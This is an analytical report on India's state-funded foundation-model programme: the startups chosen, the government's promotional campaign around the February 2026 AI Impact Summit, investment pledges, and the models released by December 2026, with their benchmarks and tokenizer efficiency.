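The government's published criteria offer a reasonable defence. Training a large model is difficult, and a team that has never done it could waste a lot of public money. Singh said proposals had to address problems in particular sectors and funding would depend on their approach, according to Outlook Business' *AI Models Seeking Govt Funding Must Address Sector Specific Problems*. By that standard, a small company with a good idea for materials research could compete with a much larger one.

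Chips were also scarce. Sachdeva reports that 43 of the proposals were for large language models that needed at least 2,000 GPUs each. Running all of them at once would have taken at least 86,000 GPUs, more than twice the 38,000 the Mission had by September 2025. The government had to reject or delay most of these proposals, however fair its reviewers were.

The awards don't follow company size. Tech Mahindra, the biggest of the twelve companies, received the smallest known award, while in its first year alone Zenteiq received more than twice as much as Fractal. The best-funded teams all had academic expertise. BharatGen could draw on nine academic institutions, Sarvam was working with researchers at IIT Madras, and Zenteiq's founder was a professor at one of India's leading research universities.

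That fits awkwardly with the government's wider message. PIB's *Democratising AI in India* (2026) said that a lack of computing power had restricted AI development to "a few large institutions", and that subsidised chips were removing this barrier. The claim has some basis in the Mission's compute pillar, under which any eligible researcher or startup could apply for cheap GPU hours. It is much weaker for foundation models, where the largest award by far went to a consortium led by IIT Bombay.

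## How did India use its startups to promote itself?

Vaishnaw named the last eight model builders in September 2025 at an event to promote the AI Impact Summit. Over the next nine months, the government presented the twelve startups and dozens of others as evidence that India was a leading AI country.

### The campaign before the summit

At the September event, MeitY also unveiled the summit's logo, which shows a neural network spreading from the Ashoka Chakra, the wheel on India's flag. The ministry announced a startup pitching contest called UDAAN, with a focus on women and disabled founders, according to *MeitY unveils the logo and key flagship initiatives*. Vaishnaw opened the first 30 of a planned 570 data labs, meant to give students and entrepreneurs in smaller cities access to AI.

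His promise about the models was fairly careful. Entrepreneur India quoted him as saying that the models selected earlier were progressing well and that the government was "on track to unveil our models" by the summit. He did not clearly include the eight new teams in this promise, and they had just under five months until the summit opened.

In October MeitY invited entries for three competitions whose finalists would exhibit at the summit. AI for ALL was open to anyone with a product that had at least reached the pilot stage, AI by HER to teams led by women, and YUVAi to people aged 13 to 21. The prizes totalled ₹5.85 crore, according to PIB's *Government of India invites applications for three Global Impact Challenges* (2025). That is about 2% of the government's support for Sarvam.

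The competitions were a cheap way to fill an exhibition. They drew 4,650 applications and produced 70 finalists, as NDTV reported in *70 Finalists From Three AI Challenges To Showcase Innovations* (2026). More than half of the applications were for YUVAi, so many of the applicants were teenagers and students rather than businesses. Indian teams took 15 of the 20 places in both the AI for ALL and YUVAi finals. None of the twelve roundtable startups was an AI for ALL finalist.

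Modi next met the twelve startups at a roundtable on January 8. The meeting was private, but his office published their praise of India the same day, and most of them gave reporters friendly quotes.

### Vaishnaw at Davos

On January 20 Vaishnaw joined a World Economic Forum panel in Davos called "AI Power Play, No Referees", according to Digital India's *India in first bouquet of AI Nations, focused on diffusion and ROI* (2026). Kristalina Georgieva, the head of the International Monetary Fund (IMF), had described an index of countries' readiness to adopt AI. Storyboard18's *India clearly among global AI leaders* (2026) reported that she sorted countries into leaders that drive AI forward, onlookers, and a last group that has yet to make sense of it. NDTV's *India In First Group Of AI Powers* reported that she had placed India in a "second grouping".

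Vaishnaw disagreed. "India is clearly in the first," he said, according to Business Standard's *India is in top tier of AI economies, not second rung*. He questioned the IMF's criteria and said that Stanford ranked India third in the world for AI penetration, preparedness and talent.

Both could have been right, because a country can have many skilled engineers and keen users while its own models lag behind. As the speakers described them, neither ranking compared Indian models with foreign ones.

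### Modi's other AI meetings

Later in January Modi invited another group to his residence. PMIndia's *PM interacts with CEOs and Experts working in AI Sector* lists nine companies, including the IT firms TCS, Wipro and HCL Tech and businesses from the Reliance and Adani conglomerates. Experts also came from three technical institutes, including IIT Bombay, which leads BharatGen, one of the twelve startups. The two guest lists did not otherwise overlap.

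Modi told the executives to use the summit to find new opportunities and asked them to make India a "fertile destination" for AI work from around the world. He said India could repeat in AI the success of the Unified Payments Interface (UPI), a government-backed system that lets people send money instantly by phone.

The third meeting took place on February 20, during the summit (News On AIR, *PM Modi Chairs AI and Deeptech Startup Roundtable at Seva Teerth*, 2026). Modi met the heads of 16 AI and deep-technology startups at Seva Teerth, the New Delhi complex that houses the Prime Minister's Office. Deep-technology companies make products that depend on difficult science or engineering. PMIndia's *PM holds roundtable with CEOs of AI and deeptech startups* lists all 16, and none of the twelve startups from January is among them. Their work included gene therapy, crop monitoring, cybersecurity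 and access to justice.

The government again used the word "startup" loosely. Rubrik, one of the 16, is an American company listed on the New York Stock Exchange, and Glean, Abridge and Credo AI are also based in the United States. Modi encouraged the group to trust domestic products.

| Date in 2026 | Modi's guests | Some of what he asked for |
|---|---|---|
| January 8 | The twelve | Models that follow the four principles and promote Indian languages |
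| Late January | Executives of large companies, and academics | Indian technology in key sectors, and AI that is transparent, impartial and secure |
| February 20 | 16 AI and deep-technology startups | Products suited to India's needs, and strong data governance |

The official accounts of the two startup meetings contain very similar praise. In January, according to PMIndia, the twelve startups said that the centre of gravity of AI innovation and deployment was "beginning to shift" towards India. Six weeks later, a completely different group said that the momentum of AI innovation and deployment was "increasingly shifting" there. Both groups also praised India's environment for AI and said that the country was now firmly on the global AI map. Officials probably reused the earlier text, so these passages are better evidence of the government's message than of what the founders thought.

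### The summit as a showcase

The summit ran from February 16 to 21 at Bharat Mandapam, a convention centre in New Delhi. The organisers had planned to finish on February 20 but kept the exhibition open for an extra public day, according to PIB's *India, Where the AI World Assembles* (2026). The exhibition covered more than 70,000 square metres and included thirteen pavilions for foreign countries and regions.

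MeitY counted about 6 lakh (600,000) visitors and more than 850 exhibitors, according to LatestLY's *India AI Impact Summit 2026 Concludes with Landmark Global Declarations* (2026), an ANI report. The implied average of 100,000 visitors a day is plausible, since MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East reported around 80,000 on the first day. Vaishnaw called the event the world's largest AI summit in Digital India's *India AI Impact Summit emerged as the world’s largest AI summit* (2026). Many of the visitors were students and families at a public exhibition, so the attendance figure measures popular interest more than diplomacy.

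At least 20 heads of state and government also attended the summit, including Macron and Brazilian President Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, as Roy reported in *India’s AI embarrassment when robot dog made in China put on display* (2026). Modi posed on stage with the heads of leading AI companies, who joined hands for a photograph. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic would not hold each other's hands, which drew attention away from Modi, according to Nolan in *Inside India’s AI Impact Summit* (2026). Two of the main speakers did not appear. Jensen Huang, the head of Nvidia, cancelled because of illness, and Bill Gates withdrew a few hours before his speech.

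In his opening address, Modi invited companies to "design and develop in India" and deliver to the world. He argued that any AI model that succeeds in India can work globally. India's size and variety of languages make it a demanding test, but a model that handles Hindi and Tamil well may still be poor at Swahili.

PIB quoted Macron's praise at length. He said that India had built what no other country had, and his examples were a digital identity for 1.4 billion people, a payment system that handles 20 billion transactions a month and 500 million digital health IDs. These are all public digital services rather than AI models.

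Two of the twelve startups, Sarvam and BharatGen, presented new language models. The competition winners received their awards on the second day.

### The declaration

The summit's main diplomatic result was the New Delhi Declaration, which the government announced on February 21. The number of endorsements varies between reports because countries kept joining. The first count was 88 (86 countries and two international organisations), according to Deccan Chronicle's *India AI Impact Summit* (2026). Bangladesh, Costa Rica and Guatemala had brought it to 91 by February 24, according to IANS's *91 countries and global organisations join New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* (2026). MeitY's figure in early March was 92.

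*AI Impact Summit Declaration, New Delhi* (Embassy of India, Belgrade, 2026) lists the United States, China, Russia, Ukraine, Iran and Israel among the endorsers. The United States and the United Kingdom had refused to sign the Paris statement a year earlier, so their endorsement was a gain for India.

The declaration was easier to endorse than a treaty, however. Its short text uses the word "voluntary" ten times, and in several places the countries only "take note" of an initiative. One of these initiatives, a charter on spreading access to AI resources, had the support of only 22 countries, fewer than a quarter of those that endorsed the declaration.

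Thirteen AI developers, some of them Indian, also made two voluntary commitments: to publish anonymised data on how people use their systems, and to improve testing in underrepresented languages and cultures. The second was close to India's own case for building models. *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Stuart Russell, a computer scientist, called it a good sign that there were any commitments at all. Mark Brakel of the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risks, objected that the official outcome left out child safety, national security and loss of control over AI, although they had come up constantly in the corridors.

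### Disorder and a robot dog

The first day went badly for many of the startups that the summit was supposed to promote. Around midday, security staff cleared exhibitors out of the hall without warning because Modi was coming. The gates stayed closed until about 6 pm. In the meantime, someone took the display devices of NeoSapien, an Indian startup that makes wearable AI products. Its founder, Dhananjay Yadav, told Nolan that he had left them there after being assured that the area was secure. The Delhi police later recovered them.

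Visitors complained about long queues, entry codes that did not work and poor phone reception. One attendee told MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East that some food vendors would not accept UPI, the payment system Modi had held up as a model for Indian AI. Police closed roads for visiting leaders all week, and the traffic stranded speakers across the city.

Vaishnaw apologised on the second day and said the organisers had set up a "war room" to deal with problems, The Pioneer reported in *Minister apologises for summit chaos* (2026). He also called the response to the summit "phenomenal". The entrepreneur Priyanshu Ratnakar complained of "optics over execution", according to Millennium Post's *Minister Vaishnaw apologises for AI Summit Day 1 issues, promises smoother experience*. Mallikarjun Kharge, president of the opposition Congress party, said the government's incompetence had embarrassed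 India globally.

A more damaging story concerned a robot dog at the stall of Galgotias, a private Indian university. Neha Singh, a professor of communications there, told the state broadcaster DD News that the university's centre had developed the robot, which it called Orion. Internet users recognised it as the Go2, which the Chinese company Unitree sells for $1,600 and up. Singh then said that she had never explicitly claimed that the university built it.

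The university also changed its account. On February 17 it complained of a "propaganda campaign", but a day later it apologised and said Singh had been "ill-informed" and had no authority to speak to the media, Roy reported.

The organisers told the university to leave. Krishnan of MeitY said the government did not want such exhibits to continue, according to The Pioneer's *Robot dog claim at AI summit triggers storm*. Abhishek Singh, also of MeitY, said the controversy should not overshadow the work of other exhibitors. That was fair, since the university was not one of the twelve startups and had no part in building the government's foundation models. But the government was asking visitors to believe in technology made in India, and the robot gave them a reason to doubt other exhibitors' claims.

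### Sarvam at the G7

Indian officials continued the campaign abroad after the summit. For example, India's embassy in Sweden republished Modi's article *Shaping a Human-Centric Future for AI* (2026), in which he described innovators showing "cutting-edge" products in New Delhi.

The most prominent appearance by one of the twelve was at the G7 summit in Evian, France, where Sarvam's co-founder Pratyush Kumar attended a working lunch on AI on June 17 with the leaders of the G7, a group of seven large advanced economies. The other executives included Altman, Amodei, Demis Hassabis of Google and Alexandr Wang of Meta, according to IANS's *India AI firm joins G7 tech talks in France* (2026). Arthur Mensch of the French company Mistral and Aidan Gomez of the Canadian company Cohere also attended.

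IANS wrote that Sarvam's inclusion reflected India's growing role in the global conversation on AI. This seems right, since the other companies IANS named all came from G7 countries or had their main AI laboratory in one. The invitation is much weaker evidence about Sarvam's technology, because Mistral and Cohere are their countries' best-known AI developers and Sarvam was probably invited for a similar reason.

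### What did India gain?

Supporters of the campaign can point first to investment. On February 20, Vaishnaw said infrastructure pledges had passed $250 billion, with about $20 billion more from venture capital, according to News On AIR (2026). MeitY later used the more cautious figure of over $200 billion. The table shows the largest pledges and some others that Nolan and LatestLY reported.

| Investor | Amount | Purpose |
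|---|---|---|
| Reliance | $110 billion over seven years | AI and data infrastructure |
| Adani | $100 billion by 2035 | Data centres that run on renewable power |
| Microsoft | $50 billion by 2030 | AI across the whole Global South |
| Google | $15 billion | An AI hub in Visakhapatnam, on India's east coast |
| Lightspeed | $10 billion | Venture capital |
| General Catalyst | $5 billion | Venture capital |
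| Blackstone and partners | $600 million | A stake in Neysa, an Indian AI cloud startup |

Reliance and Adani, both Indian conglomerates, pledged a combined $210 billion, so most of the money in the headline figure was domestic. Vaishnaw expected over $200 billion within two years, but Reliance and Adani would spend only about $50 billion in that time if they spread their spending evenly. NBC News' *India’s AI summit draws global leaders, big pledges and some chaos* (2026) compared their $210 billion with more than $630 billion in expected spending by American technology giants.

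Businesses from both conglomerates had attended Modi's late-January meeting, so the campaign may have encouraged them to pledge. It is hard to know how much they would have invested anyway. Microsoft had already committed $17.5 billion to India the year before.

Startups received far less money than was pledged for data centres. None of the investments in the table was for any of the twelve by name, though venture capital funds will presumably back some Indian AI companies, and Soket, one of the twelve, raised $27 million later in 2026.

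The evidence on customers is weaker still. OpenAI became the first customer of TCS's data-centre unit. Anthropic opened an office in Bengaluru and said India had become its second-largest market, which meant more competition for Sarvam. In January the founders had told Modi they needed help reaching users, and none of these deals provided it.

The best argument for the campaign is diplomatic. MLex's *New Delhi Declaration unites US, EU, China behind India-led AI framework* (2026) called the declaration a "diplomatic victory". During the summit India also joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance to secure computer chip supplies, after friction between the two countries over Russian oil.

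Closer ties with the United States fit awkwardly with the push for sovereign models. Michael Kratsios, the White House's science and technology adviser, told the summit that no country could realistically be completely self-sufficient in technology. He wanted other countries to build their AI on American technology. Mark Surman, the president of Mozilla, told Nolan that the photo opportunities made the summit look like it was all about Silicon Valley's impact in India, but that away from the cameras he had seen real interest in open-source and sovereign AI.

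### Did the publicity run ahead of the models?

When the summit opened, South First's *Confusion, poor management and theft mark the first day* (2026) reported that India was unveiling twelve indigenous foundation models that supported the country's 22 official languages. This cannot have accurately described the twelve startups' work. Intellihealth was building a model to read brain signals, which doesn't need 22 languages, and Shodh AI was building one to discover materials. MeitY did not launch the speech models of Chariot, which is probably Gan under a new name, until November.

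The government was also behind on its GPU target. In September 2025 it aimed to have 50,000 GPUs by the end of the year, according to Entrepreneur India. In March 2026 it still had a little over 38,000, and MeitY was promising another 20,000 within weeks.

After the summit, Vaishnaw said the quality of the Indian models had surprised industry leaders, given how few resources the developers had (ANI, *AI Summit has attracted $250 bn investment for infrastructure*, 2026). Visitors tend to be polite to their hosts, so tests such as the one in which Google's Gemma 4 beat Sarvam's model are a better guide to quality.

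Modi's speeches were mostly about ambitions, which is defensible because publicity for a new industry has to describe what it hopes to build as well as what it has finished. That does not excuse telling the public that twelve models were ready. The government had a good story without the exaggeration, because Sarvam and BharatGen had new models to show less than a year after it chose Sarvam and five months after it chose BharatGen.

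## What models have the twelve released?

By December 2026, at least seven of the twelve projects had released a model. Sarvam, BharatGen and Gnani released theirs around the time of the February summit, and Avataar, Soket, Zenteiq and Chariot released theirs later in the year. Chariot is a new company that appears to have replaced Gan in the programme. Sarvam's largest model compares well with foreign open-weight models from 2025. The models from BharatGen, Soket and Chariot are far smaller than the ones the government had announced.

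### Sarvam 30B and 105B

Sarvam built two language models, with 30 billion and 105 billion parameters. It trained both from scratch in India on computing power from the IndiaAI Mission, according to Sarvam AI's *Open-Sourcing Sarvam 30B and 105B*. By March, anyone could download the weights from AIKosh or Hugging Face, a website for sharing AI models, as Open Source For You's *Sarvam Releases 30B And 105B LLMs Under Apache 2.0* (2026) reported. Their Apache 2.0 licence lets people modify the models and use them in commercial products.

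Sarvam trained its 30B model on 16 trillion tokens (short words or pieces of longer ones) and its 105B model on 12 trillion. The training data included web pages, computer code, mathematics, specialist texts and synthetic data generated by software. Sarvam devoted "a substantial portion" of its multilingual training to the ten most-spoken Indian languages, but its announcement gives no percentage.

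Sarvam uses both models in its own products. The 105B model powers an AI assistant called Indus. The 30B model, which Sarvam designed to handle multilingual voice calls on limited hardware, powers Samvaad, a platform for conversational agents (Sarvam AI's *sarvam-30b-gguf*).

### How a mixture of experts works

Both Sarvam models are mixture-of-experts models. They split part of each layer into many smaller networks, called experts, and use only a few of them for each token. An ordinary ("dense") model uses all its parameters for every token, so doubling its size roughly doubles the computing needed.

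Sarvam 105B has 128 experts to choose from in these layers. Sarvam AI's *sarvam-105b-fp8* gives the details of the design, which works roughly like this:

1. A small network called a router scores the 128 experts for the current token.
2. The eight experts with the highest scores process the token.
3. One extra "shared" expert also processes it, whatever the router chose.
4. The model combines the nine results and passes them to the next layer, where another router chooses again.

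The routers learn during training which experts to use. Despite the name, nobody assigns an expert to a subject such as Tamil or algebra.

In total, the model uses 10.3 billion parameters per token, or just under 10% of the 105 billion. Generating text therefore takes about as much computing as with a dense model of 10 billion parameters. But the design doesn't save memory, because the next token may need different experts, so the computer has to keep all 105 billion parameters loaded. In the compressed version that Sarvam publishes, each parameter takes up about one byte, so together they take up roughly 105 gigabytes, more than the 80 gigabytes that a standard Nvidia H100 chip holds.

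### How Sarvam's models score

Sarvam published its own comparison of the 105B model with three open-weight models of broadly similar size. One is OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B, and the other two are Chinese. The table shows percentage scores on five of the fourteen tests.

| Test | Sarvam 105B | GPT-OSS-120B | GLM-4.5-Air | Qwen3-Next-80B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 90.6 | 90.0 | 87.3 | 90.0 |
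| GPQA Diamond (advanced science) | 78.7 | 80.1 | 75.0 | 77.2 |
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 88.3 | 90.0 | 83.3 | 87.8 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software bugs) | 45.0 | 50.6 | 57.6 | 34.5 |
| Tau2 (multi-step tasks with tools) | 68.3 | 65.8 | 53.2 | 55.0 |

Sarvam AI concluded that the model "matches or outperforms" most models in its class. Excluding a web-browsing test with incomplete scores, it beat GLM-4.5-Air on twelve of thirteen tests and Qwen3-Next on eleven. It beat GPT-OSS-120B on only five, though several of the gaps between those two models were small. It also beat a May 2025 version of DeepSeek's R1, which is more than six times as large, on five of nine tests.

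These are good results for a company that had never trained a model this large. But the comparison was already dated when Sarvam published it, because all of these rival models came out in 2025.

The 30B model is less impressive next to its rivals. It scored 66.5% on GPQA Diamond, while four of the five other reasoning models in Sarvam's table scored at least 71.5%. Sarvam's announcement also gives two different scores for this model on AIME 2025, 88.3% in the text and 80.0% in the table. The higher figure matches the 105B model's score, so someone probably copied it by mistake.

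Sarvam wrote a new test for Indian languages. It translated 110 English prompts on general conversation, science, mathematics and coding into each of the 22 scheduled languages, and presented every translation both in the language's own script and in Latin letters, which many Indians use in messages. Google's Gemini 3 then compared pairs of answers from different models and picked the better one based on fluency, use of the right language and script, usefulness and verbosity. Sarvam 105B won 90% of its comparisons on average, and the 30B model won 89%.

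Google's Gemma 4 beat a 30-billion-parameter Sarvam model in every Indian language on a different kind of test, L3Cube-IndicQuest v2. L3Cube's researchers asked for facts about India, while Sarvam's judge also rewarded fluent answers in the right script. Those results and the figures above can both be right, because a model can write excellent Hindi and still get Indian history wrong. Gemma 4 is also newer than Sarvam's model. On the whole, L3Cube's test deserves more weight for questions of fact, because its makers weren't selling one of the models.

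### BharatGen's Param2

BharatGen unveiled Param2 at the summit, as Digital Terminal's *BharatGen Launches 17B Parameter Sovereign Multilingual AI Model* reported. It is also a mixture of experts, and uses 2.4 billion of its 17 billion parameters for each token. It supports English and all 22 scheduled languages, up from Param-1, which BharatGen had trained on English and Hindi.

BharatGen's *Param-2-17B* breaks down the model's 22.13 trillion training tokens by type, which Sarvam's announcement doesn't do. About 11 trillion tokens, or half of the total, were English text, and 19% were code. Indian-language text made up about 3.5 trillion tokens, or 16%, of which roughly a trillion were labelled as Hindi. The model was built for Indian languages but learned from about three times as much English text as Indian-language text. This may be reasonable, since far more English text is available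 and models can apply much of what they learn about science or mathematics in English to other languages.

BharatGen trained Param2 in 24 days on Nvidia H100 chips. It lists "576 hours" of GPU time, but that is only the length of the run in hours, and it doesn't give the number of chips. Its energy estimate of 258,048 kilowatt-hours suggests 512 chips, because it implies an average of 448 kilowatts, enough for 512 chips at 700 watts each plus the 25% overhead that BharatGen assumed. The run would then have taken about 295,000 GPU hours. That is modest for a team that plans to build a trillion-parameter model, and less than 2% of the roughly 17.7 million GPU hours that Sarvam was due to receive (4,096 chips for six months).

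BharatGen compared Param2 with four foreign models in its own tests. In English, Param2 scored 57.8% on MMLU, while a 14-billion-parameter model from DeepSeek scored 73.1%. In Hindi, Param2 came first with 59.2%, ahead of OpenAI's GPT-OSS-20B with 50.3%. It also led on four of the other five Indian-language and cultural tests. The exception was Sanskriti, a test of Indian culture, where Param2 scored 66.5% and GPT-OSS-20B scored 75.1%. That result counts against the argument that India needs its own models to represent its culture properly.

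BharatGen probably put some of the models at a disadvantage by turning off "thinking", in which they work through a problem before answering. It reported a score of 66.4% for GPT-OSS-20B on English MMLU, while Sarvam reported 85.3% for the same model on a test of the same name. This nineteen-point difference is larger than Param2's lead over GPT-OSS-20B on any of the Indian-language tests. It also makes a direct comparison of Param2 and Sarvam 30B unreliable, though the gap between them (57.8% against 85.1%) is very wide for two models that use the same number of parameters per token.

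BharatGen described Param2 as an early version that needed more fine-tuning and safety checks before being used in products. Its licence bars commercial use. The model's AIKosh page (BharatGen, *Param2-17B-Thinking*, 2026) showed 94 downloads about seven months after the release. Most developers seem to have downloaded it from Hugging Face, which showed about 37,600 downloads.

Param2 was one of fifteen models that BharatGen had published on Hugging Face. Two others were Shrutam-2, which turns speech into text, and Sooktam-2, which turns text into speech. Each covers 12 languages. BharatGen had also adapted Param-1 for farming, finance, law and Ayurveda, a traditional Indian system of medicine. These small models are closer than Param2 to the government's idea of AI for particular sectors.

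Gnani's February release, Vachana, also works with speech, which was the company's focus from the start.

### Releases later in 2026

Avataar released a video model called Varya. This settles part of the uncertainty about the company's plans.

In early November the IndiaAI Mission released Soket's EKA-1 and two Zenteiq models, Dhīr 2B and Dhīr 5B, according to IANS's *IndiaAI Mission releases 2 indigenous AI foundation models* (2026). EKA-1 covers English and the 22 scheduled languages. Soket designed it for mathematics, coding, reasoning and multi-step tasks. Soket's chief executive, Abhishek Upperwal, said it was tailored to banking, financial services and cybersecurity in India. The announcement doesn't include its size, but EKA-1 is probably the 26-billion-parameter model that Telecompaper described.

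Zenteiq's models are small enough to run on a phone without an internet connection. They answer questions from documents the user supplies, so a soldier or an engineer at a remote site could search a manual without sending it to anyone else's server. They are quite different from BrahmAI, the model for science and engineering that Zenteiq had proposed. The company may be planning to build BrahmAI later.

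IANS quoted officials on the models' value to India's "strategic autonomy", but included no test results for either company's models.

### Chariot-1 and what happened to Gan

MeitY launched Chariot-1 on November 26. IANS reported that it includes a language model and a text-to-speech model, both trained from scratch in India. *India Unveils Chariot-1, Its First Homegrown Foundation Models for 11 Languages* (Faisal, 2026) lists three sizes of the language model: 10.7 billion, 1.7 billion and 745 million parameters. The largest is a mixture of experts that uses 4 billion parameters per token. Despite the headline, these were not India's first homegrown foundation models, since Sarvam and BharatGen had released models months earlier.

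The ministry counted Chariot among the first four teams selected under the Mission, where PIB had listed Gan. Faisal wrote that Suvrat Bhooshan and Parth Sarthi had founded Chariot earlier in 2026. Bhooshan had also founded Gan, whose early years an investor described in *Applying Foundational AI Models* (Roychowdhary, 2023). Sarthi, a research engineer, spoke to reporters for Gan after the roundtable. Chariot is therefore probably a new company that took over Gan's place in the programme. A simple change of name is less likely if Faisal has the founding date right.

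Chariot also works on speech, Gan's speciality. Its text-to-speech model covers English and ten Indian languages. The team reported that the model read out numbers, dates and similar text correctly more than 97% of the time in a test of 2,251 such items. In October, Chariot had announced a model that transcribes speech in real time. The company said this model was more accurate on India's ten most-spoken languages than every rival it tested, including systems from Google and ElevenLabs (Odisha Diary's *Homegrown AI lab Chariot’s new speech model outperforms Google, ElevenLabs* (2026)). The result is more striking because some of those rivals could process the whole recording before transcribing it, but it comes from Chariot's own press release.

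Chariot trained the three sizes of the language model in a single run. It calls this method Nested Training and says it was 62% faster than training the three models separately. A hospital, for example, could run the largest version on a server and the smallest on its nurses' phones.

### Why Indian scripts need more tokens

Before a model can process a sentence, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens. Most tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, which starts with the smallest units of text, finds the pair that most often appears side by side in a large sample, and merges it into a new token. This repeats until there are a fixed number of tokens, often 100,000 or more. If the sample is mostly English, most of the merges will come from English text. Common English words then get a token each, while a Hindi word may be split into single letters or even parts of letters.

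The way computers store Indian scripts adds to the problem. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan and Kezendirane explain in *Agaram 2.5B* (2026) that a Tamil consonant and the vowel after it form one written letter, but the computer stores the vowel sign separately. A tokenizer that splits text at those signs cuts words into many small pieces. On their samples, the tokenizer of Qwen2.5, a Chinese model, needed 9.44 tokens per Tamil word and 1.35 per English word. The tokenizer they built for Tamil needed 1.55 per Tamil word.

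Arimbur, Ghosh and Sam (2026), in *The Indic Token Tax in 2026*, measured this for 25 combinations of Indian language and script. For 2,009 sentences professionally translated into each language, they divided the number of tokens in that language by the number in English. A ratio of 2 means the same content needs twice as many tokens as in English. The table shows four of the languages.

| Language | GPT-4 | DeepSeek-V3 | GPT-4o | Sarvam 30B and 105B |
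|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | 4.78 | 2.81 | 1.57 | 1.31 |
| Tamil | 7.63 | 3.07 | 1.98 | 1.47 |
| Odia | 12.48 | 5.58 | 5.01 | 1.43 |
| Santali | 12.76 | 6.44 | 13.72 | 1.81 |

Developers usually pay per token, so a higher ratio means a higher bill. Answers also take longer to generate, and less text fits into the context window, the amount a model can handle at once. The reduced capacity matters more for Param2, whose window is 4,096 tokens, than for Sarvam 105B, whose window is about 128,000.

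OpenAI reduced the problem a lot between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, at least for larger languages. Sarvam's advantage is greatest in smaller languages. Its tokenizer was the only one by an outside developer that stayed below 2.6 for every language Arimbur and colleagues tested.

Chariot tried another method, called IndicShift. Many Indian scripts have a common ancestor and use different shapes for the same set of sounds. Hindi and Bengali, for instance, both spell the word for lotus with their letters for "ka", "ma" and "la", but an ordinary tokenizer treats these as six unrelated characters. IndicShift converts 1,012 characters from 12 scripts into a shared alphabet of 350 letters. A model can then treat the two spellings as the same word, and what it learns from Hindi text can help it with Bengali.

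According to IANS, Chariot found that IndicShift improved performance on Indian languages by 5% to 8% for the same amount of computing, without making English or code worse. It also needed up to 2.5 times fewer tokens than "OpenAI's GPT tokeniser". Faisal left out "up to", which matters because a 2.5-fold reduction would be surprising for a typical Indian language. GPT-4o uses 1.82 times as many tokens for the median Indian language as for English, and dividing that by 2.5 gives 0.73, which is fewer tokens than English needs. The reduction is easier to believe for a language like Odia, or in comparison with the older GPT-4.

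Gnani has worked on the same problem. It reported in April that its tokeniser averages 1.88 tokens per word across Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and Telugu, against 2.01 for Sarvam 30B (*Technical Research Gnani.ai SLM / Tokeniser* (2026)). Gnani's used fewer tokens than Sarvam's in Tamil and Telugu but more in Hindi and Bengali. The results need checking, because the scores for Sarvam and Google's Gemma 3 are identical to four decimal places in three of the four languages.

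A good tokenizer makes a model cheaper and faster to run, but not necessarily more accurate. Arimbur and colleagues acknowledge this, and they did not measure the quality of the models' answers.

### How they compare with current foreign models

The government wanted startups to rank among the top five in the world in their fields when it selected Soket, Gnani and Gan in May 2025, according to Analytics India Magazine's *With 34000 GPUs, IndiaAI Mission Backs Soket AI, Gnani.ai, Gan.AI*. Chariot's speech results may meet that standard for Indian languages, but there is no good evidence that any of the language models does.

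Price is the strongest reason to use Sarvam 105B. Arimbur and colleagues estimated what a customer-service bot handling 100,000 conversations a month would cost at list prices in November 2026. The table shows three of the models they priced.

| Model | English | Hindi | Odia |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sarvam 105B | ₹3,600 | ₹4,700 | ₹5,100 |
| DeepSeek's Flash model | ₹6,800 | ₹19,100 | ₹37,900 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5 mini | ₹9,400 | ₹14,900 | ₹47,300 |

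DeepSeek's Flash model is current and has open weights, which makes it a natural rival to Sarvam 105B. It costs about twice as much as Sarvam in English and four times as much in Hindi, because it uses the same inefficient tokenizer as DeepSeek-V3. DeepSeek charges half as much outside peak hours, which makes it slightly cheaper than Sarvam in English, but Sarvam still costs about half as much in Hindi. An Indian bank that mostly needs simple answers in Hindi would have good reason to choose Sarvam.

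Quality matters more than price for harder work, where the evidence from L3Cube-IndicQuest v2 and IndicDBBench, the test of database queries, favours foreign models. Neither test compares Sarvam 105B with the best open-weight models of late 2026, such as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Sarvam 105B trailed some of its 2025 rivals at fixing software bugs, so it would probably trail newer models by more.

Foreign developers are also working harder on Indian languages. In October, Nvidia gave its open Nemotron 3.5 Super model extra training in them. *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports that the team generated about 2.83 trillion tokens of text in 22 Indian languages, mainly by translating English documents. BharatGen used a comparable 3.5 trillion tokens of Indian-language text for Param2, although the two teams count tokens differently. Nvidia intends other developers to use its collection too,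 so the company could help the twelve as well as compete with them.

A model trained on translated text won't satisfy everyone who wants a sovereign model. A Hindi version of an American web page teaches a model Hindi grammar and vocabulary, but the people, places and assumptions in it are still American. This creates an opportunity for Indian developers who can collect original books, broadcasts and conversations.

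Kumaresan and colleagues, a small team, used that approach to train a 2.5-billion-parameter model on a collection of text that was 58% Tamil and included thousands of scanned books. It translated between Tamil and English better than both a small version of Gemma 4 and Sarvam-1, an older Sarvam model of similar size. The team spent about $13,900 on computing and services for the whole project, including an earlier model. They acknowledged that the model's factual knowledge was weak, a common problem for models this small.

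### What they promised and delivered

The table compares each organisation's original plan with what it had released by December 2026. A dash means none of the sources above reports a release.

| Organisation | Planned model | Released |
|---|---|---|
| Sarvam | Language models of 70 billion, later 120 billion parameters | Language models of 30 billion and 105 billion |
| BharatGen | Text, speech and image models of up to 1 trillion | Language model of 17 billion, and speech models |
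| Soket AI | Language model of 120 billion | EKA-1, probably 26 billion |
| Gnani | Voice model of 14 billion | Vachana, for speech |
| Gan | Speech model of 70 billion | Through Chariot, a language model of 10.7 billion and speech models |
| Avataar | Models of up to 70 billion for farming, health and government | Varya, for video |
| Zenteiq | Science and engineering model | Dhīr, 2 billion and 5 billion, for working with documents |
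| Tech Mahindra | Model of 8 billion for Hindi dialects and other languages | – |
| Fractal | Reasoning models of up to 70 billion | – |
| Genloop | Three language models of 2 billion each | – |
| Intellihealth | Brain-signal model of 20 billion | – |
| Shodh AI | Materials model of 7 billion | – |

The five organisations marked with a dash may still have released models, because a company can do so without a government launch. All five joined the programme in September 2025, several months after Sarvam, Soket, Gnani and Gan.

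Sarvam came closest to its original plan, although its model's 105 billion parameters are not directly comparable with the 70 billion it first announced. If the planned model was going to be dense, it would have used almost seven times as many parameters per token as Sarvam 105B does.

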